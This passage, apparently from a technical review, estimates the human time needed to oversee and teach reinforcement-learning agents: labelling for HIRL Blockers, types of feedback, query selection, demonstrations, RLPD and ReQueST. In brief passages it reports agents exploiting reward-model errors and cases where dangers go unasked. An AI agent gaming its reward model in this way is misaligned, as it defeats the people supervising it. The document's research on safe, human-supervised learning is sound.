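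Twelve events give only a rough estimate of $\rho$. If the dangerous actions occur independently, the true average could plausibly be from 6 to 21 per hour, so labelling could take between 7 and 24 hours. The team should also compare the start of the pilot with the end, because $\rho$ rises as the agent learns. The number of examples is the hardest term to know beforehand. The team can train trial Blockers as the labels come in and see how quickly the misses decline, but it will probably have to revise its first guess.

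A pilot also shows whether a person can keep up with the agent. HIRL requires the guard to stop an action before it happens, which rules out inherently fast tasks. Slowing the robot down helps the guard but may make the agent learn too slowly.

The guard should record the reason for each intervention, because people don't only step in to prevent accidents. In *Q-OIL*, Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) had eight people supervise a simulated robot, and about 40,000 of the roughly 200,000 recorded steps were human interventions. The supervisors tended to step in when the robot stopped making progress. Counting every intervention step as a danger would give a $\rho$ of 5 and badly underestimate the labelling time. *Harnessing human expertise for high-precision robotic assembly in industrialized construction* separates safety takeovers, which prevent a situation the robot may not recover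 from, from interventions that deliberately show it how to handle rare situations. The log of a pilot run could use the same distinction.

Besides labelling, someone has to prepare the training, put the glasses back after each episode and perhaps stay in the room after the Blocker has taken over. The table adds invented but realistic figures for these tasks.

| Task | Assumption | Human hours |
|---|---|---|
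| Setup | Demonstrations, camera checks, instructions for the guard | 2 |
| Labelling | 0.5 s × 600 × 150 | 12.5 |
| Resets during labelling | 750 one-minute episodes, 20 s per reset | 4.2 |
| Idle watching and later resets | 20 hours of training under the Blocker | 20 |
| Total | | 38.7 |

The formula accounts for less than a third of this total. The team would save the most time by reducing the 20 hours at the end, for instance by having one person look after several robots.

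When labelling takes up most of the time, lowering $\rho$ can usually save more time than lowering $t_{\text{human}}$. In the 110-day version of Pong, judging each observation in 0.1 seconds instead of 0.8 would still leave 14 days of labelling. Starting with a new agent instead of a trained one cuts the time by a factor of 600. A team can also lower $\rho$ by starting episodes close to the danger, as in Space Invaders, or by asking the person to look only at risky or unfamiliar situations.

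The remaining option is a Blocker that needs fewer examples. Saunders and colleagues suggest that the guard could explain why an action is catastrophic, which takes longer but gives the Blocker more to learn from. The extra time may be small, because only the catastrophic observations need an explanation. If explanations of ten seconds each halved the number of examples needed in Pong, the person's time would fall from 4.4 hours to about 2.4, but nobody has tested whether they would have that effect there. Prakash, Khatwani and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Safety in Reinforcement Learning Using Model-Based Architectures and Human Intervention*, got a more accurate Blocker from the same number of labels by collecting them from an agent that planned with a learned model.

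Lowering $\rho$ saves time, but the guard still has to stop $N_{\text{cat}}$ dangerous attempts. A guard who misses one attempt in 100 has about a 70% chance of letting at least one through in 120 attempts. A miss is harmless in an Atari game, but it could injure someone when a real robot is working near people. That risk is a good reason to collect as many examples as possible in simulation.

### The cost of constant oversight since 2017

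Some robots now learn a task in an hour or two, so a person can watch the whole run and nobody has to train a Blocker. Runs this short may also contain too few dangerous attempts to train one. The longest run in *UniIntervene++* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) took about 82,000 steps, and at the $\rho$ of a trained Pong agent it would probably contain at most one dangerous attempt.

Having to watch the robot still limits how much training a team can do. Lin and colleagues write that current systems need a skilled operator to monitor training continuously, and Liu and colleagues call this need for constant vigilance a "human bottleneck". Operators often have to control the robot as well. Across the five tasks in *UniIntervene++*, people controlled an average of 54% of the steps when training with HIL-SERL, and 77% on towel folding. A learned takeover agent reduced the average to 0.77%.

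Such percentages are a poor guide to how long a person has to be present. In the longest run, the robot learned to move a ring in 131 minutes, and a person controlled 0.3% of the steps, or about 24 seconds. But Lin and colleagues kept human takeover as a safety backstop, so somebody presumably had to be on hand throughout.

Other published figures have similar gaps. The construction study counts only 12 to 15 minutes of "installer supervision" in a three-hour run, and counting the whole run would make the figure 12 to 15 times as large. The robot times in *Mulligan* (2026) leave out resets, placing objects and the operator's pauses, and the researchers did not log how long their sessions lasted. Anyone who plans from these figures will probably set aside too little time.

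A real drop in takeovers doesn't guarantee that people work less overall. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) points out that demonstrations, labels, audits and approvals may take more time while takeovers take less.

Sharing people among several robots more directly reduces the time people spend watching each robot. In *HELP* (Zhai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), two people supervised twelve robots. One sat at a virtual-reality station and took control of whichever robot needed help, while the other walked around, watched the robots, called for takeovers and reset the scenes. That is ten minutes of human time per robot-hour, compared with at least an hour when each robot has its own operator.

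That figure excludes the time needed to train the remote operator, which Zhai and colleagues say can be weeks or months. The operator also has a lot to do. For a task in which the robot puts a beaker into a refrigerator, the training data included 201 human recoveries in the first round and 242 in the second. The robot's success rate rose from 20% to 80%. The experiments didn't include a comparison with one operator per robot, so it is unclear how much human time the arrangement saves for the same result.

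One person walking among twelve robots can't judge every action before it happens the way the guard in HIRL does. That was acceptable here because Zhai and colleagues treated a dropped beaker or a spill as a failed attempt, not a catastrophe. If even one accident is unacceptable, a team should plan for one guard per robot until another safeguard has proved reliable.

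## Choosing what to ask people for, and when to ask

When a person teaches the agent instead of guarding it, a team can save that person's time by asking for a different kind of answer or by asking only when the answer is likely to help.

### Evaluations, advice and comparisons

Suppose again that a robot arm is learning to clear glasses from a table. A person can give it evaluative feedback by saying "good" or "bad" after a movement, or action advice by telling it which way to move next. They can also give a preference comparison by watching two recordings of the robot at work and picking the better one.

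Evaluation takes little skill, because the person only has to recognize a good result, not know how to produce one. Advice takes more skill. Arzate Cruz and Igarashi write that a person who shapes the policy directly should know a near-optimal one. But advice can carry more information. Bignold, Cruz and colleagues (2020), in *Human Engagement Providing Evaluative and Informative Advice for Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, measure this in bits. Naming one of $n$ equally likely actions conveys $\log_2 n$ bits, so recommending one of eight actions conveys three bits, while a yes-or-no evaluation conveys at most one. Advice also comes before the action, so it can prevent a mistake. But if the advice is wrong, the agent may never try the action that would have worked best.

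A comparison conveys about one bit of information and takes a few seconds. *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019) notes that people find it much easier to compare whole stretches of behaviour than single actions, because they can see the outcomes. *Understanding the Relationship between Interactions and Outcomes in Human-in-the-Loop Machine Learning*, by Cui, Koppol and colleagues, explains that comparisons can even produce an agent better than its teacher, because the agent doesn't have to assume that either option was a good one.

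In one experiment, people gave advice more often and more accurately than evaluation, although evaluation seems easier to give. Bignold's team tested 20 students in Mountain Car, a simulation in which an underpowered car must rock back and forth in a valley to gain enough speed to climb out. Ten students rated the car's last action, and ten told it to accelerate left or right. All 20 heard the best strategy beforehand and had half a second per step to press a key. The advisers gave input on more than twice as many steps, and their input was almost twice as accurate (p < .001). Accuracy can't exceed 100%, so the evaluations can't have been right much more than half the time, which is hardly better than guessing.

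Bignold and colleagues suspect that many keypresses arrived a step late. In Mountain Car, "accelerate left" is usually still good advice one step later. But an untrained agent has often switched actions by then, so a late "bad" penalizes the wrong action. The advantage of advice could be smaller in a task where the right action changes quickly. Even in Mountain Car, advice was least accurate in the middle of the valley, where the right action changes.

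The evidence is weak that advisers also responded to a larger share of their opportunities. The p-value was .11, and the researchers counted results as significant up to .1146, the exact p-value of another of their comparisons.

### What the agent does with an answer

TAMER, short for "training an agent manually via evaluative reinforcement", learns to predict the person's ratings. It fits a function $\hat{H}(s,a)$ to the ratings $h_i$ collected so far, for example by minimizing

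$$\sum_i \left(h_i - \hat{H}(s_i,a_i)\right)^2$$

and then picks the action with the highest predicted rating. The agent doesn't plan ahead, on the assumption that the person has already considered the consequences when rating an action.

Fitting a single value to all of a person's ratings of an action works badly if the person's standards change as the agent improves. A trainer might praise a virtual dog for shuffling towards a target when it previously only sat still, then scold it for shuffling once it can walk. After ten ratings of +1 and ten of −1, the best fit for shuffling is zero, the same as for an action the trainer has always been indifferent to.

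COACH (convergent actor-critic by humans) handles this case better. It interprets a rating $f$ as an advantage, meaning how much better the action was than what the agent usually does in that state. The policy $\pi_\theta$ has adjustable parameters $\theta$, and each rating changes them by

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha f \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

where $\alpha$ sets the size of the change. Praise makes the action more probable and scolding makes it less probable, starting from the current policy. The dog therefore shuffles more while shuffling is an improvement and less once it isn't. If the trainer gives no rating, nothing changes. That is reasonable if silence means "as good as usual", but the trainer may just have looked away.

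Policy shaping uses the person's input as evidence about which action is right. Suppose each vote for or against an action is correct with probability $C$, and the action has $\Delta$ more votes for it than against. If it was equally likely to be right or wrong beforehand, the probability that it is right is now

$$\frac{C^\Delta}{C^\Delta + (1-C)^\Delta}$$

With $C = 0.8$, the probability is 80% after one vote in favour and 94% after two. The agent combines these probabilities with those from its own experience, so a few votes can guide it early on and its own results can correct them later.

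The harm from wrong advice depends on how the agent uses it. *Learning Shaping Strategies in Human-in-the-loop Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2018) tests four methods with simulated teachers. One adds the teacher's signal to the reward, one adds it to the value estimates, one adds it only when the agent chooses an action, and one sometimes replaces the agent's choice with the teacher's. In Cart-Pole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, advice on 1% of steps sped up learning with all four methods when it was right 80% of the time. When advice came on every step but was right only half the time, it was worse than no advice, and the method that replaces the agent's choice never settled on a policy.

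Comparisons train a reward model first. The model of Christiano and colleagues, $\hat{r}$, scores every step, and the Bradley-Terry formula turns the total scores of two clips into the probability that a person prefers clip A:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{\exp \sum_t \hat{r}(s^A_t,a^A_t)}{\exp \sum_t \hat{r}(s^A_t,a^A_t) + \exp \sum_t \hat{r}(s^B_t,a^B_t)}$$

If A's total is 2 points higher than B's, the model predicts an 88% chance that the person chooses A. The training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the person's choice. The loss is 0.13 if the person chooses A and 2.13 if they choose B, in which case training pushes the two totals towards each other. The agent then learns by ordinary reinforcement learning, with $\hat{r}$ as its reward.

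Taken literally, the formula implies that people almost never make mistakes when one clip is much better than the other. Christiano and colleagues instead assume a 10% chance that the person answers at random. The predicted probability then can't exceed 95%, so one careless click has a limited effect on the model.

### How many answers a task needs

Suppose a person wants one of 1,024 equally likely behaviours, and the agent has to find out which by asking yes-or-no questions. Each answer can at best halve the number of candidates. Since $1{,}024 = 2^{10}$, the agent needs at least 10 answers, even if the person never makes a mistake.

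With mistakes it needs more. If each answer is independently wrong with probability $p$, it conveys at most $1 - H(p)$ bits, where

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

When 20% of answers are wrong, each answer conveys at most 0.278 bits. Identifying the behaviour reliably then takes at least about 36 answers on average (10 / 0.278). This minimum is about 19 answers at an error rate of 10%, 84 at 30% and 344 at 40%.

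Clearer questions can therefore save time even if they take longer to answer. Suppose a slower replay doubles the time per answer but cuts the error rate from 30% to 15%. The minimum number of answers falls from 84 to 26, and the total time falls by more than a third.

Real tasks need many more answers than this bound suggests. A neural network can represent far more than 1,024 behaviours, and few questions split the candidates evenly. If the agent can already predict an answer with 95% confidence, even a perfect teacher's reply conveys only 0.29 bits on average. People also repeat their mistakes, so asking again may not help. *Learning Kernel-Based MDPs from Episodic Preferential Feedback* (2026) adds that one bit about a whole episode does not directly show which steps made it good or bad. The agent can also usually ask only about behaviour it has already produced, which may not include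 anything good early in training.

Christiano and colleagues used 700 human comparisons for each of their simulated robot tasks, or 35 to 58 minutes of work at their contractors' usual pace. For Atari games they used about 5,500, according to *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* (2021). That paper describes the results with human preferences as mixed, because some agents did better than agents trained on the true reward and others did worse.

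Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021), in *PEBBLE*, looked for ways to get more out of each answer. An untrained agent moves at random, so a person asked to compare two of its clips sees two kinds of flailing. In PEBBLE the agent therefore explores alone before it asks anything. Its only reward in this phase is

$$r^{\text{int}}(s) = \log \lVert s - s^{(k)} \rVert$$

where $s^{(k)}$ is the $k$-th nearest of the states it has already visited. This novelty bonus gives the teacher more varied clips to compare.

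PEBBLE also reuses old experience. Every new batch of answers changes the reward model, so the rewards stored with earlier steps go out of date. Lee and colleagues recalculate all the stored rewards after each update. This makes off-policy learning possible and lets the agent learn more from the same answers.

Letting the agent explore alone first saves human effort but requires extra environment steps. That trade-off is worthwhile in the simulations Lee and colleagues used. On a real robot, the bonus could lead the agent into danger before the person has given any feedback.

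### Which questions to ask

An agent may have thousands of clips but can ask people about only a few pairs. It can choose pairs at random, choose those whose answers are hardest to predict, or train several reward models and choose the pairs on which they disagree most.

Uncertainty and disagreement can point to different questions. Suppose three reward models each predict the chance that a person will prefer the first clip.

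| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Average | Expected information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two equally good clips | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 bits |
| A fast clip and a careful clip | 5% | 50% | 95% | 50% | 0.48 bits |

The average prediction is equally uncertain for both pairs. But for the equally good clips, all three models predict a 50% chance that the person will prefer either one, so the answer can't show which model is right. The models make different predictions about the fast and careful clips, so asking about that pair can show which is right. The last column measures this disagreement as the uncertainty of the average prediction minus the average uncertainty of the individual models.

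Choosing questions by model disagreement is sensible and takes little computation, but it isn't always better than choosing at random. Christiano and colleagues found that it made performance worse on some tasks, possibly because models can disagree about strange clips that a good policy would never produce. Ideally, the agent would ask the question whose answer is likely to improve its behaviour most, but finding that question takes too much computation, because the agent would have to predict how its policy would change after every possible answer.

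In the newest work, the robot also uses what people have already taught it. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) starts with a robot arm that has learned from a few demonstrations. Someone who teaches it to carry coffee may keep the cup upright but forget to keep it away from people. The method sorts the features of the task into well taught, neglected and irrelevant. The robot keeps what it learned about the well-taught features, discards what it learned about the neglected ones, and assumes the irrelevant ones don't matter. It then asks the questions it expects to be most informative, which are mostly about the neglected features. It can also tell the person which feature to look at.

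With simulated people, this approach did 13.0% better than standard question selection after five questions and 11.3% better after ten. Merker and colleagues then had 12 real people answer ten questions for each of two tasks. Discarding the neglected lessons and explaining the questions each significantly improved the learned reward (p < .001), and the two worked best together. Explanations also made the work feel easier, though people didn't significantly prefer having them.

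The result is impressive for ten answers, but the researchers told the robot which feature was neglected, so the human study didn't test what happens when the robot misidentifies it. In simulations with one neglected feature, explanations helped at first, but performance later declined because people who look only at distance can't teach the robot how to balance distance against keeping the cup upright.

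### When to ask

Another way to ask people fewer questions is to ask only when learning stalls. *Selective Progress-Aware Querying for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Muraleedharan and J H, 2025) presents SPARQ, a method in which the agent asks for help if its performance drops by more than a set amount or hasn't improved for a set number of steps. The agent can ask only a fixed number of questions and must wait after each one before asking again. The person answers with an action, which the agent carries out in place of its own.

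Muraleedharan and J H tested this on a simulated arm that picks up a cube, using a program they call an oracle in place of a person.

| When the agent asks | Final success rate | Share of question budget used |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 61% | 0% |
| At every step | 100% | 26.6% |
| At random steps | 100% | 12.6% |
| When progress stalls (SPARQ) | 100% | 13.2% |

SPARQ halved the number of questions compared with constant asking, but so did asking at random. The result therefore supports asking less often, but doesn't show that watching progress helps. The researchers say the task was simple enough for help to be useful at almost any time. The agent sees the position of the cube and has to choose a position for the gripper, so it has little to get stuck on. Watching progress might have an advantage on a harder task, but this experiment can't establish that.

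People can also decide for themselves when to give feedback. In *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Coroiu, Vogt and colleagues (2026) used virtual reality to compare this with asking for feedback at fixed intervals. Their 44 participants sorted crates while a robot carried the crates through a workshop, and judged whether the robot kept enough distance from others. Some participants had to answer after every third delivery, while others could press a button whenever they liked.

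People who had to answer gave more ratings, an average of 9.2 compared with 5.2 when answering was voluntary, without reporting a higher workload. But 93% of their ratings were positive, and the ratings were a poor indicator of how safe they felt, which the researchers measured with a questionnaire afterwards. Voluntary ratings were 78% positive and were a much better indicator.

The prompts may have been badly timed, since they appeared just after the robot had completed a delivery, when people had a reason to be pleased with it. The researchers also didn't train a robot on the ratings, so it is unclear which set would have produced better behaviour. If feedback is purely voluntary, some people may never give any. Coroiu and colleagues excluded four participants for that reason. It seems sensible to let people object at any time and also ask them a few well-chosen questions.

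Advice seems to help most at the start. Yu and colleagues had ten volunteers advise an agent in a tiny version of Pac-Man, with two pieces of food and one ghost. Each volunteer completed five training runs, usually lasting 1 to 1.5 hours each. Early advice worked far better than the same kind of advice spread over the whole run or given mainly at the end. The design may have exaggerated the difference, because the learning methods steadily reduced the weight of human input from 1 to 0 over the 30,000 episodes, so late advice could not have had much influence.

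Asking people for all their comparisons at the start of training would be a mistake. As the agent improves, it reaches situations that weren't in the early clips, where it can find behaviour that the reward model wrongly scores highly. Christiano and colleagues found that collecting comparisons throughout training improved performance and stopped the agent from exploiting such errors.

### Scripted teachers and real ones

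Many studies of feedback efficiency use a scripted teacher, a program that answers from the task's true reward. Its answers are free, consistent and unaffected by boredom, so a low number of them is only a rough guide to the human work a task would need.

*OPRIDE* (2026) reports good results with as few as ten queries on Meta-World, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks. Those tasks have a built-in reward that can be used to answer the queries automatically, so the result doesn't show that ten answers from a person would be enough. The method also works offline, so it starts from stored behaviour, which somebody has to collect first. *UBP2* (2026) uses a stricter test, in which the agent begins with no stored behaviour, pretrained reward model or model of the environment, so label counts from the two settings aren't comparable.

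*Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares scripted and human teachers on seven sets of simulated robot data. Four people who don't work in robotics gave the human answers for the arm tasks. The average score was 78.6 with scripted answers and 75.5 with human ones. Most scores barely changed, but on one walking task the score fell from 108.1 to 90.8. This suggests that scripted results often carry over to real people, but that a team should check its own task before relying on them.

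Real people can also be better teachers than simulated ones. In Yu and colleagues' study, volunteers trained better Pac-Man agents than a simulated teacher did, even though the simulated teacher always followed an optimal policy. It accepted only one way to win, while the volunteers accepted several, including moving towards the ghost when that was the quickest way to the food.

### How people's answers go wrong

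Delay matters most when people rate a live agent. If the agent takes ten actions a second and a person takes half a second to react, the rating arrives five actions late. Yu and colleagues let their volunteers slow the game down and repeated the last piece of advice until the person changed it. Comparisons largely avoid the problem because the person watches a recording and the answer applies to the whole clip.

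Repeated questions also wear people out. Bignold and colleagues cite work by Cakmak and Thomaz that found a stream of questions made some teachers "turn their brain off" or lose track of what they were teaching. By the information bound, a tired teacher whose error rate rises from 20% to 40% conveys about a tenth as much information per answer, so a break may save more time than it takes.

People also prefer praise to criticism. In Mountain Car, 66% of evaluations were positive, even though the agent was still learning. Too much praise can change what the agent learns. The agent lost one point per step until it reached the top, and each positive evaluation added one point. Praise at every step would therefore cancel the penalty for never reaching the top.

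The most serious safety problem is that an agent may not ask about a danger it has never met. Suppose three reward models have learned from clips of the glass-clearing robot working alone, and all of them score fast movements highly. When somebody reaches across the table, all three may still give the highest score to a fast sweep past the person's arm, and because their scores agree, the robot doesn't ask. The scores agree because the models' training data has the same gap. Watching for stalled progress wouldn't help either, since the robot is clearing glasses faster than before.

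Merker and colleagues' method can miss dangers in a similar way. It chooses questions about a given list of features, so those questions can't cover a hazard that isn't on the list. It is also unlikely to choose questions about a hazard it has wrongly classed as irrelevant.

Asking people to compare recordings of a real robot cannot prevent the first accident, because the robot has already moved by the time they see the recordings. Merker and colleagues showed people simulated movements instead, because carrying out arbitrary ones on a real arm would be unsafe. They point out that if the unsafe movements were filtered out, people would never see the behaviour they would reject, and the reward model would overrate it. Simulation lets people reject a dangerous movement before a robot makes it, but only if someone has simulated that movement.

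### A guide to choosing

The table assumes that another safeguard handles catastrophes, since none of these kinds of feedback can reliably prevent the first one.

| Feedback | What the person must be able to do | Most information per answer | Best suited to | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | Recognize a good or bad result quickly | 1 bit for yes or no | Slow tasks with clear results, and objections people raise themselves | Late ratings, too much praise, changing standards |
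| Action advice | Know the right action in advance | $\log_2 n$ bits for $n$ actions | The start of training, when the teacher knows the task well | Wrong advice that keeps the agent from finding a better way |
| Preference comparison | Tell which of two recordings is better | About 1 bit | Goals that are easy to recognize but hard to demonstrate or score | Many answers needed, and no questions about unfamiliar dangers |

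## Using demonstrations, simulators and learned models before live training

A team can prevent some accidents and avoid many ordinary trials by giving the agent experience from elsewhere before live training. Demonstrations show it where the reward is. Offline data, meaning stored steps from earlier attempts or other policies, lets it estimate the value of actions it hasn't taken itself. Failures in a simulator do little harm. A learned model, which predicts what an action will do, lets the agent test a plan without carrying it out.

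### Starting near the end of a demonstration

In the 20-step lock, an agent that presses at random needs about a million episodes to succeed once, or 121 days at ten seconds each. The search is much shorter if somebody records one successful run and can set the lock to any point in it. The agent first starts with 19 correct presses already made, and it finds and remembers the last one after two episodes on average. It then starts with 18 presses made, finds the 19th after about two more episodes, and finishes with the 20th, which it already knows. Learning all 20 presses this way takes 40 episodes on average, or just under seven minutes.

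The starting point has to move back gradually. If it moves back $m$ steps at a time, the agent must guess $m$ new presses in a row at each stage, so the average number of episodes is

$$\frac{20}{m} \times 2^m$$

That is 128 episodes for moves of five steps and 2,048 for moves of ten. With a single move of 20 steps, the search is the same as the original.

*Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration* (2018) applies this idea to the Atari game, starting episodes near the end of the demonstration and gradually moving the starting point back to the beginning. An earlier method also started episodes from demonstrated states, but not in this order. The paper found that the order was vital for getting any benefit from the demonstration.

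*First return, then explore* (2020) describes this "backward algorithm". The agent starts near the end of a demonstration and trains until it scores at least as well as the demonstration, then moves to an earlier starting point. Each episode lasts only as long as the rest of the demonstration plus a few frames, so the early episodes are short. The paper's demonstrations came from the agent's own earlier exploration, so it was easy to use several and pick one at random for each episode.

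*Overcoming Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Demonstrations* (2017) starts some episodes at random points along a demonstration instead. If every episode in the lock started that way, the agent would need about 240 episodes on average, because many would begin too far from the goal or in a part it already knew. This is still far fewer than a million, but a real game is longer than the lock and leaves less room for error.

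All these methods need a way to put the agent into a chosen state. *Backplay* (2018), which draws its starting points from a window near the end of a demonstration, states this requirement explicitly. A simulator can load a saved state, but on a real robot somebody may have to push the plug halfway into the socket before every episode, and nobody can set up some states, such as a glass in mid-fall. The agent also still fails during the trials. The agent in the lock makes about 20 wrong presses on average, which is too many if each one injures someone.

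*Learning Sparse Control Tasks from Pixels by Latent Nearest-Neighbor-Guided Explorations* (2023) describes a method that needs no special starting points. The agent gets a bonus when its observation is close enough to one from a demonstration. The method multiplies the bonus by $\alpha$ for each step between the demonstrated state and success. With $\alpha = 0.9$, matching a state ten steps from success gives about 35% of the full bonus, so the agent has an incentive to keep moving towards the goal.

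### Why copying a demonstration is often not enough

An agent that copied the recorded presses would open the lock without exploring. Behavioural cloning copies demonstrations of more complicated tasks by training a policy to predict the demonstrator's action in each state. It works less well when the task varies or takes many steps.

Suppose a robot trained to copy demonstrations chooses correctly on 99% of steps, and any error ruins the attempt. It will finish a 20-step task 82% of the time but a 300-step task only 5% of the time. A real robot can recover from many errors, but an error often takes it somewhere the demonstrator never went. It then has no example of how to get back, so its next action is more likely to be wrong. *Interactive Imitation Learning in Robotics* (Celemin, Pérez-Dattari and colleagues, 2022) describes this as a mismatch between the teacher's trajectories and the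 learner's. Corrections made during the robot's own attempts reduce the mismatch because they cover the states its mistakes lead to.

More demonstrations can also help, but they take time. *Cycle-of-Learning for Autonomous Systems from Human Interaction* (Waytowich, Goecks and Lawhern, 2018) cites a self-driving car that learned to steer from about 100 hours of human driving.

Another drawback of imitation is that the agent also copies the demonstrator's inefficient actions. In *Overcoming Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Demonstrations*, the agent therefore copies an action only where its value function scores the demonstrator's choice above its own. This lets the agent outperform the demonstrator, as long as the value estimates are right.

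### Mixing old and new data with RLPD

Ball, Smith and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data*, asked whether an ordinary off-policy algorithm could use old data without imitating it or training on it beforehand. Their method, RLPD (reinforcement learning with prior data), takes half of every training batch from the stored data and half from the agent's new attempts. *SERL* (2024) uses RLPD as its core algorithm for real robots, and HIL-SERL also builds on RLPD.

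In the lock example, stored data saves trials. The last press of one successful run earns a reward of 1, and repeated updates on that run spread the value back to the first press without any new presses. With a discount factor of 0.97, the first press ends up with a value of $0.97^{19}$, or about 0.56. RLPD makes many updates for each new step so that value spreads back quickly, and it uses ten value networks to limit overfitting.

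A successful run contains no wrong presses, so the network has to estimate their value without data. Suppose that at step 11 the right button is worth 0.76 and the wrong one is worth 0, but the network estimates 1.5 for the wrong one. The policy then selects the wrong button, and the update for step 10 moves towards 0.97 × 1.5, or about 1.46, instead of the correct 0.74. The error spreads to earlier steps and can keep growing, because the network's training targets are computed from its own rising estimates.

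Ball and colleagues limit these guesses with layer normalization, which rescales the signals inside a network to a fixed size. If $\psi(s,a)$ is the list of rescaled signals, with length at most 1, and $w$ is the list of weights that turns them into an estimate, then

$$|Q(s,a)| = |w^\top \mathrm{relu}(\psi(s,a))| \le \lVert w \rVert \, \lVert \psi(s,a) \rVert \le \lVert w \rVert$$

where relu replaces negative signals with zero. However strange an action is, its estimate can't exceed $\lVert w \rVert$, so it is unlikely to be much higher than the values already in the data.

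Layer normalization made a large difference on three simulated tasks in which a robot hand spins a pen, opens a door or moves a ball. When Ball and colleagues cut the stored data from 500 trajectories to the 22 human demonstrations among them, RLPD still did better than earlier methods, but without layer normalization it made no progress on any of the three tasks.

RLPD also did well with poor data. In six simulated mazes where the stored routes were all suboptimal, it learned to reach the goals with less than a third of the steps given to earlier methods. Across the main benchmarks, it took about 10,000 new steps to catch up with methods that had trained on the data beforehand.

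Drawing half of each batch from old data and half from new matters most when there is a lot of mediocre old data. If an agent adds 10,000 new steps to a store of a million old ones and samples uniformly from the whole store, only about 1% of each batch is new. Ball and colleagues found that filling the store with old data helped at first but limited later improvement. The exact split mattered less, although using only old data didn't work.

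Bounded estimates don't make exploration safe. Ball and colleagues chose layer normalization partly because it doesn't discourage the agent from trying unfamiliar actions. If the demonstrations show only careful behavior, a dangerous action may still get the highest estimate, and the agent will try it. Their experiments measured performance in simulation and didn't count accidents.

### Failing in a simulator first

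A simulator can provide the failures that careful demonstrations leave out. For example, it can simulate a robot knocking over a glass 10,000 times, with no one needing to clean up between attempts.

What the agent learns is only as reliable as the simulator. Suppose the robot nudges a glass at 0.5 metres per second. Friction stops the glass after a distance of

$$d = \frac{v^2}{2 \mu g}$$

where $v$ is its speed, $\mu$ the coefficient of friction and $g$ the acceleration due to gravity. If the simulator sets $\mu$ to 0.5, the glass slides 2.5 cm. On a wet table with a $\mu$ of 0.25, it slides 5.1 cm. A policy that safely nudges glasses 4 cm from the edge in simulation would push them off the real table.

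Developers can vary the friction during simulated training so that the policy has to leave a margin. They can also run the real robot slowly at first. Halving the speed cuts the sliding distance to a quarter, so even on the wet table the glass would move only 1.3 cm. Neither precaution helps with something the simulator leaves out, such as a person who reaches for the same glass.

A policy pretrained on other tasks can also save trials. An agent that already succeeds on 20% of attempts, as Zhai and colleagues' beaker robot did at first, gets a reward about once in five episodes, so it doesn't have to search blindly for its first success. Somebody still has to deal with the results of the four in five attempts that fail.

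A good starting policy also increases the labelling time needed to train a Blocker. If pretraining made the glass-clearing robot's dangerous actions ten times rarer, the guard's 12.5 hours of labelling would become 125.

### Asking people about behaviour that hasn't happened

*Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) presents ReQueST, a method for asking people about accidents before any occur. A network first learns from recorded steps how the environment responds to actions. The software uses this network to generate hypothetical behaviour, and a person labels each step as good, unsafe or neutral. The labels train a group of reward models, and the cycle repeats until the person is satisfied. The agent begins to act only after that, using the learned network to plan and choosing the plan with the highest predicted reward.

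ReQueST looks for four kinds of behaviour to ask about:

- Behaviour on which the reward models disagree, because a label is likely to change them.
- Behaviour with a high predicted reward, which exposes bad behaviour that the models mistake for good.
- Behaviour with a low predicted reward, which adds examples of danger.
- Behaviour unlike anything the person has labelled before.

For each kind it searches for the trajectory $\tau$ that maximizes

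$$J(\tau) + \lambda \log p(\tau)$$

where $J$ measures how well the trajectory fits the purpose and $p$ is its probability under the learned model. A high $\lambda$ keeps the behaviour realistic. A low $\lambda$ allows stranger behaviour, which may be more informative but harder for a person to judge.

Asking about low-reward behaviour partly solves the problem of reward models all sharing the same gap. In a simulated car race, leaving out these questions did more harm than leaving out any other kind, because the car rarely reached unsafe states unless the software searched for them.

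The clearest safety result comes from a small navigation task in which the agent trained in one corner of a map, far from a trap, and then started from the opposite corner, close to it. ReQueST learned to recognize all the unsafe states without visiting any, and its agent never entered the trap. Agents that got feedback only on states they had reached in training learned nothing about the trap and failed 75% of the time.

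Reddy and colleagues designed this task to favour hypothetical questions. They wrote the model of movement by hand, and the software could ask about any position on the map, even one the agent couldn't reach in one step. When the agent was tested from its usual starting corner, ReQueST did no better than the alternatives and sometimes worse. Programs with access to the true reward gave all the labels, so these experiments didn't show whether people could provide them.

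Reddy and colleagues began by collecting data for their learned models with random actions, which can themselves be dangerous. They point out that one model can serve many later tasks, which spreads the harm over all of them, and they suggest replacing the random actions with safe human demonstrations.

### The 3D test with real people

Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022) tried that suggestion in *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*. Their agent moves around a simulated arena with a first-person view and tries to eat three apples, one of them behind a gate. In one version the arena has no walls, and falling off the edge counts as a safety violation.

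Twenty contractors explored for eight hours each, with instructions to go everywhere but stay on the platform. Their 160 hours of work produced about 15,000 recordings of up to 15 seconds, so at most about 62.5 hours were play. A network learned from these recordings to predict what the agent would see next. Contractors then watched clips generated by the network and used a mouse to sketch a curve for each clip showing how well the agent was doing at every moment. Rahtz and colleagues report that 700 of these sketches took ten hours. At their figure of about 90 seconds per sketch, the total would be 17.5 hours, but exploration took most of the human time either way.

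| Agent in the arena with a cliff edge | Apples eaten, out of 3 | Falls |
|---|---|---|
| ReQueST with sketches | 2 | 3 to 20 times fewer than standard reinforcement learning |
| ReQueST with good, unsafe and neutral labels | Barely 1 | Not the main comparison |
| Standard reinforcement learning | 3 | More than 900 during training, even in the best case |
| Random actions | 1 | In about half of the test episodes |

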